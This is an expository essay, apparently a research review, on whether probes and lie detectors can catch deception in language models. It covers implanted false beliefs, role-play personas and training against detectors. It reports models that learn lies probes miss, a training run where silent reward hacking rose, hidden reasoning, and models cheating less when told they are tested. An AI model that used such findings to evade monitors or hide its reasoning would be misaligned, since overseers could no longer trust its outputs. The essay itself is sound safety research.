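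Dunning (2011), in *Get thee to a laboratory*, considers the theory plausible but says that many psychological findings count against it. Dunning suggests that people may deceive better by not caring about the truth. This would cause much the same problem for a detector, because someone who never works out what is true has no knowledge of it to hide.

Egan (2011), in *Self-deception is adaptive in itself*, argues that self-deception is useful enough that it could have evolved even if it didn't help people deceive others. McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, in *Protesting too much*, question how credible self-deceivers are, and note that what they say often differs from what they think. If so, self-deception may be incomplete and leave some of the usual signs of deception.

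Later evidence is indirect. Scientific American's *Living a Lie* describes 2012 research in which the psychologist Cameron Anderson showed that overconfident people seem more competent to others and have higher status. This supports the idea that a flattering self-image can influence others, but it does not show that self-deception makes particular falsehoods harder to detect.

Harnad (2011) asked why unconscious robots would bother to misinform themselves to misinform others. A robot has no nervous voice or blush to hide, but if its developers monitor its internal states for signs of lying, believing its own falsehood could help it pass their checks.

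### Beliefs that training implants

Developers can give a language model a false belief by training it on documents written as if a falsehood were true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply models hold such beliefs. For each of 24 false facts, they trained a copy of Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 AI-written documents, such as news articles and textbooks, mixed with ordinary web pages. They taught one copy that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

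The trained models used most of these facts in related tasks, such as writing a program for a smart oven. They usually kept believing a fact even when another model argued against it or when Slocum and colleagues told them they had just been trained on something false. The main exceptions were facts that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could recognise it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

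Ordinary truth probes rated most of the implanted falsehoods as true and the facts they replaced as false. They often did the same when a persuasive prompt, rather than training, had introduced the falsehood. But the model tended to abandon these prompted beliefs when challenged, so the probes' ratings did not show how firmly it held them.

In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in a smaller model and trained probes to find the false ones. The probes found most of them, but missed every false fact about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. These were the most plausible falsehoods. A more complex probe might still have distinguished them from the true facts. The successes are also hard to interpret, because the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages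 do, and the probes may have detected this difference rather than disbelief.

A model can also learn to accept whatever false facts appear in a particular part of its prompt. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in a tag before each document. They then put new facts in the tag. On simple questions, the original model treated the new fact as its own knowledge 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

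Sutradhar and Roger looked for hidden disbelief with a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into the words they point towards. In the original model, a false fact in the prompt made words such as "false" and "wrong" appear in the lens's output. After training, false facts produced these words no more than true facts did. The trained model might still represent doubt in some other way, and it abandoned the false facts more easily under pressure than models trained separately on each one.

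A company could use such methods to make its chatbot sincerely tell customers that a dangerous product is safe. The company would be deceiving its customers, but a probe might find no conflict in the chatbot. The evidence of deception would be in the training documents, the prompt and the company's knowledge of the product.

Training meant only to make a model lie can also change its beliefs. Cooney and colleagues found that earlier models trained to lie often did not verifiably believe the opposite of what they said. When a detector fails to flag one of these false statements, the statement may not have been a lie.

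### Playing a character

Some beliefs seem to belong to a character rather than to the model in general. In *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, researchers trained a model on documents stating that Qwen3 believes certain falsehoods. The model acted as though it believed them only when its prompt identified it as Qwen3.

In Ghosh's experiment, models from four families called 41% to 89% of the false beliefs of 1500 true when they played a scholar of that period, compared with 3% to 6% without the role. The readings of truth probes changed with the answers, but removing what the probes read made little difference.

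The probes might have been reading the wrong part of the text, so Ghosh also trained one at the point where the model gives its answer. Its readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but the signal it picked up accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. Ghosh tested only linear probes, and is less certain about the mechanism than about the effect.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found that role-play had little effect on what models represent as true. They scored statements on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Training Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Darwin raised scores by only 0.05 for falsehoods those figures would have believed. They also found that probes favoured these falsehoods over similar ones the figures would have rejected, so both studies show that a role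 can shift a probe's readings. The studies used different prompts and statements, which makes the size of the shifts hard to compare.

The models playing historical figures also gave up these beliefs easily. When someone replied that many experts disagreed, the models stood by 14% of the falsehoods but 65% of the true statements that the character would also have believed. With equal numbers of each, a person without access to activations could judge about 75% of the statements correctly by trusting only those that a model defended.

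More extensive training had stronger effects. When Sturgeon and colleagues trained models on descriptions of a character's values and on the character's reflections about itself, the models defended 62% of the character's false beliefs, and the score for those beliefs rose by 0.12.

The largest shift came from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly in many other situations. Falsehoods that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28. Across a wider range of falsehoods, the model defended 56% when challenged and used 82% in later reasoning. This model is closer to the one Haralambiev describes, which believes its harmful behaviour is good and so has no inner conflict for a probe to find.

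A prompt may be enough to produce a deep persona in some models. Berczi, Kim and colleagues report in *PersonaScope* that a two-sentence prompt worked at least as well as training in GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. A reader doubted this because another study had found large differences under adversarial questioning.

### Does "deceiving" name anything in the computation?

The claim that a model is deceiving someone is an intentional description, meaning that it attributes beliefs and goals to the model. An algorithmic description covers which numbers the network computes and how it uses them. A detector that reads activations has to connect the two descriptions.

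The connection between a model's internal states and its behavior is sometimes simple. Some models have a "refusal direction", a pattern in their activations that reliably makes them refuse a request, so researchers can measure refusal directly. Deception might have a similar pattern, or it might combine several simpler states, such as a belief about the world, a belief about the listener and a goal. A model might also use different mechanisms depending on how someone words a question.

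There may also be no particular part of the computation that corresponds to deceiving. A chess program may "know" that one move is better than another only because its search through many future positions favours that move, and no single step in the search contains this knowledge. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle described a visitor who sees all of a university's colleges and libraries, then asks where the university is. Looking for deception in one part of a network could be a similar mistake.

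A probe can learn from examples without anyone solving this problem, and it may still catch many lies if the connection is only partial. But someone has to label the examples, and they usually judge what the model believes from its behaviour. A model's representation of a simple fact, such as the capital of France, may also be much easier to find than its opinion about whether a safety measure is adequate.

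Levinstein and Herrmann argue in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* that behaviour gives only limited evidence of what a language model believes. People reveal their beliefs in many ways, while a language model only produces text or probabilities for text. Asking it what it really thinks does not solve this, because the request is part of the prompt and can influence the answer. Psychologists have a similar difficulty when the wording of a question hints to participants what to believe.

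Researchers now have more behaviour to study because agents can write programs and use tools, as in the smart-oven test. A model's own account of its beliefs is less informative, since the evidence that models can observe their internal states is still "fairly messy" (Shiller, 2026, *LLM Introspection*).

*Truth is not a direction* (Jansma, 2026) argues on logical grounds that no probe on a model's internal representations can fully capture truth. The argument adapts the logician Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define its own truth. One example is the sentence "This probe rates this sentence as false." If the probe rates the sentence as true, it is false, and if the probe rates it as false, it is true, so the probe is wrong either way. This rules out a probe that is right about every possible sentence, but it does not prevent a probe from catching ordinary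 lies. A lie detector also has to find what the speaker believes, which may differ from what is true.

### Which cases are deception?

Whether these cases count as deception depends on the definition. On the traditional definition, a deceiver intentionally causes a belief that is false and that the deceiver believes to be false. On Leonard Dung's goal-based definition, described earlier, behaviour is deceptive if it occurs because false beliefs serve the system's goals.

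| Case | Traditional definition | Goal-based definition |
|---|---|---|
| A true statement or an omission meant to mislead | Yes | Yes, if the false belief serves the speaker's goals |
| A self-deceived speaker | No, unless an unconscious belief and intention count | Yes, if the speaker makes the claim because others' false beliefs serve the speaker's goals |
| A speaker who doesn't care what is true | No, if the speaker has no belief that the claim is false | Yes, if the speaker makes the claim because others' false beliefs serve the speaker's goals |
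| A model with an implanted belief | No, though its developers may be deceiving people | Only if the model makes the claim because users' false beliefs serve its own goals |
| A character that the user knows is fictional | No | No |
| A character that the user takes to be real | Only if the model knows its claims are false and intends the user to believe them | Only if the model plays the role because the user's false beliefs serve its goals |

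The goal-based definition covers some sincere falsehoods, which a probe for lies would miss. It also suggests a test that does not require finding a belief inside the model. Researchers can change whether a false belief in the listener would help the model reach its goal, and see whether its behaviour changes. For example, a sales agent might leave out a product's faults only when its instructions reward it for completing a sale. This would be evidence of deception even if everything the agent said was true. If the agent left out the faults in every case, the omission might only be a habit from training.

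## Do the signs survive training that penalises them?

A developer who can recognise a sign of deception can use it to test a finished model, or penalise it during training in the hope of making the model honest. Researchers have found that the penalty sometimes works and sometimes produces a model that still deceives but no longer shows the sign.

### Two ways to avoid a penalty

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the kinds of attempt that score well more common. Suppose a model answers an awkward question 100 times, giving 60 true answers, 38 lies that a detector catches, and 2 lies that it misses. If developers penalise the lies the detector catches, those lies become rarer, but the 2 missed lies escape the penalty, as the true answers do. If users also prefer the missed lies to the truth, those lies score highest, and training can make them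 the model's usual answer.

According to the selection argument, a penalty on detected deception favours either honesty or deception without the sign, whichever is easier to reach from where the model starts. If the model never tells a lie that the detector misses, training has no such lies to strengthen, and honesty is the only way to avoid the penalty. If it does tell some, it can come to evade the detector without planning to and without any information that the detector exists.

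The argument does not predict the outcome in a particular case. In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. According to the paper, qualitative arguments still dominate the discussion.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking, or taking shortcuts to a high score, was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

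During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them also rose, from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who tracked only the terms might have concluded that the model was cheating less.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, every 1,000 hacks at the start would have become about 1,260 by the end. Silent hacks would have risen from 112 to about 459, while those the model mentioned would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. This is a rough estimate because the 26% refers to features associated with hacking, not confirmed hacks.

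Google also had a comparable run from after it hid the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is evidence that the penalty caused the fall.

The result fits the selection argument. The model was already taking some shortcuts silently, so training only had to make this more common. At the end, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks, but the run does not show what longer training would have done. Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

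### Lie detectors in preference training

Developers often train chatbots on people's preferences between pairs of answers, which can reward lies that people don't recognise. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested whether a lie detector could correct the problem. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, a finance chief asks an app's AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened. The assistant's records show that the app recommended unsuitable material to under-age users, but the deceptive answer denies any incident.

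Cundy and Gleave trained a probe on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. They simulated cheap reviewers who preferred lies, and expensive reviewers who recognised lies but saw an answer only if the probe flagged it. A lie the probe missed earned 2 points, a truthful answer 1, and a lie the probe caught −1.

Suppose the probe catches a share t of lies and the model cannot tell which ones. On average, a lie then earns

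2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t,

which beats the 1 point for honesty only if the probe catches less than a third of lies. But a model that can tell which lies the probe will miss earns 2 points for each of them, even if they are rare. The best strategy is therefore still to lie, and the experiment tested whether training would find it.

The answer depended partly on the training method. One method, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each question and strengthens those that score best. Trained this way, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters lied in more than 85% of its answers once the probe caught less than roughly 70% to 75% of lies. That rate is far above one third, which suggests that the model had learned which lies the probe would miss. DPO uses only the prepared pairs of answers, so the model has little chance to discover what the probe misses. It produced deception rates below 25%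 at realistic levels of detector accuracy.

| Training method | Lies the probe caught during labelling | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

It also mattered how far training let the model move from its starting point. GRPO maximised

reward − β × D,

where D is the relative entropy between the trained model's answers and the starting model's (the measure that Cachin applied to hidden messages), and β sets how much this difference counts. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, deception fell towards zero as β rose. When β was below 0.05, about 90% of the answers were lies that the probe missed, and they became increasingly formulaic as β fell.

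Some of the sign remained even in the most deceptive models. After training with the probe that caught 57% of lies, nearly all of the model's answers scored just low enough to avoid an alarm, but many still scored much higher than truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught them, but it would also have caused more false alarms.

### Larger models and subtler lies

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, July 2026) extended this work to Llama 3 models with up to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with up to 32 billion. When the probe caught 99% of the lies in the training data, undetected lies made up 34% of the answers from the smallest Llama model and 14% of those from the largest. This decline with model size was reliable when the probe caught at least 80% of lies.

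Larger models were also more honest before this training. The smallest gave deceptive answers about 80% of the time, partly because they made things up, and the largest gave them less than 20% of the time. The improvement with size may therefore be due as much to this starting point as to the probe. But when probes caught at least 90% of lies, reinforcement learning did leave the larger models with less undetected deception than they had just before that stage.

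False alarms are a practical obstacle. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the probe on a different collection of lies and set it to catch 90% of them, it flagged more than 30% of the truthful answers in the Qwen experiments.

Training may also change the kind of deception that a model uses. The team compared two sets of instructions for the language model that judged the answers, the stricter of which explicitly covered misleading omissions. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the judge labelled 30% of 200 answers deceptive under the stricter instructions before training, and 23.5% under the other set. After training with a probe that caught 70% of lies, the figures were 74% and 57.5%. A person checked the 33 answers that then received different labels, and agreed with the label from the stricter instructions on 28.

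In one of these answers, a museum's AI assistant responds to a curator who asks whether the collection is ready for a gala. According to the assistant's records, a prized Ming vase is probably counterfeit, but the assistant doesn't mention this and talks about a new exhibit and a desk instead.

The probes also missed most of the lies that models told spontaneously. Hollinsworth and colleagues usually collected lies in the models' own words by instructing them to deceive, but some answers were deceptive without any instruction. The probes recognised the instructed lies almost perfectly, but flagged only 9% of the spontaneous ones from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those from the 70-billion-parameter model. When the team paired each spontaneous lie with a truthful answer to the same question, the probes scored the lie higher only 53% to 72% of the time.

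An overall score can hide this weakness. Only about 4% of the larger model's lies in the test were spontaneous, so a probe that caught every instructed lie and 2% of the spontaneous ones would still catch about 96% of all the lies.

Hollinsworth and colleagues do not treat the blind spot as strong evidence that the probe is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle. Several disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did. In one case, an AI system reported a security breach in a diplomatic convoy, and the judge still classified its answer as deceptive, so some of the labels may be wrong. If most are right, a penalty based on this probe would barely affect the deception that the model produces without being told to deceive.

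In both studies, the probe influenced only the labels, and it read the original model's activations while that model processed the answers. A trained model could therefore evade the probe only by changing what it wrote. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite research showing that models can also learn to evade activation probes when training directly rewards them for it. They cite other work in which developers prevented this by keeping the model close enough to its starting point or giving the probe's penalty enough weight.

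### When a model has to write its reasoning down

Training cannot remove a sign if the model can't deceive without producing it. This is the main argument for relying on written reasoning. Most people can multiply 7 by 8 in their heads but need paper to multiply two ten-digit numbers. A language model performs a limited number of steps for each word it writes, so on a long enough problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. If a deceptive plan is complicated enough to require this, penalising the reasoning might make the model abandon or disguise the plan, but the model could not carry it out without writing anything. Smith and colleagues likewise judged in 2025 that models could hardly manage a complicated deception without this text.

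The argument does not cover easy deceptions, since denying a fault need not take more steps than admitting it. Many reward hacks are also simple, which may be why the model in Google's run could carry them out without writing out its reasoning. Even when the argument applies, it guarantees only that the necessary information passes through the text. People may be unable to read it, because models can learn to reason in private codewords.

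The title of Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) states the basic problem, and results from 2026 give some idea of its size. In Google's run, the model left 11.2% of its hacks out of its reasoning even at the start of training. Cheng also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than all current models on CoTControl, a benchmark of how well models can control their written reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model because the benchmark did not exist yet.

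A model with such control might be able to keep a simple plan out of its reasoning. That is easier than solving a hard problem without writing down the steps, so neither result shows how hard a task must be before a model has to write out its reasoning. Developers could measure this by giving a model increasingly difficult tasks, with and without written reasoning, and recording the difficulty at which it starts to fail without the reasoning. They would have to repeat the test for each new model.

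The limit also depends on the network's design. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (September 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use recurrent depth, a technique that lets a network repeat some of its layers before it writes the next word. If a network repeated all its layers ten times, it could take about ten times as many sequential steps without writing any more text. Some plans that an older model had to write down would then leave no written sign.

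### Testing with a detector or training against it

A detector's score is better evidence of honesty if training has not rewarded the model for improving that score. Cundy and Gleave therefore recommend that developers who use one detector for labelling keep another to check whether the model has adapted to the first. The second detector needs to rely on a different sign, because training that removes a shared sign would defeat both.

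Developers can also select for undetected deception by retraining a model until the detector stops raising alarms, even if the detector is never part of the reward. Suppose the detector catches 90% of deceptive versions and never flags an honest one, but only 1 in 20 retrained versions is honest. Of 200 versions, all 10 honest ones pass, and so do 19 of the 190 deceptive ones, so about two thirds of the versions that pass are deceptive. If half of the retrained versions were honest, the figure would be about 9%. Developers learn more from an alarm if they find out what caused it and change that part of the training than if they just retrain and test again.

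Keeping a detector for testing does not help if the model behaves differently during tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes a task designed to tempt Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and come from one environment.

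OpenAI calls reasoning about oversight or feedback "metagaming", and warns that it may not stay visible in a model's written reasoning. If a model deceives only when it thinks nobody is testing it, even a perfect detector will find nothing in the test. Developers can look for this by also running the detector during ordinary use, as long as they don't use its alarms to train the model.
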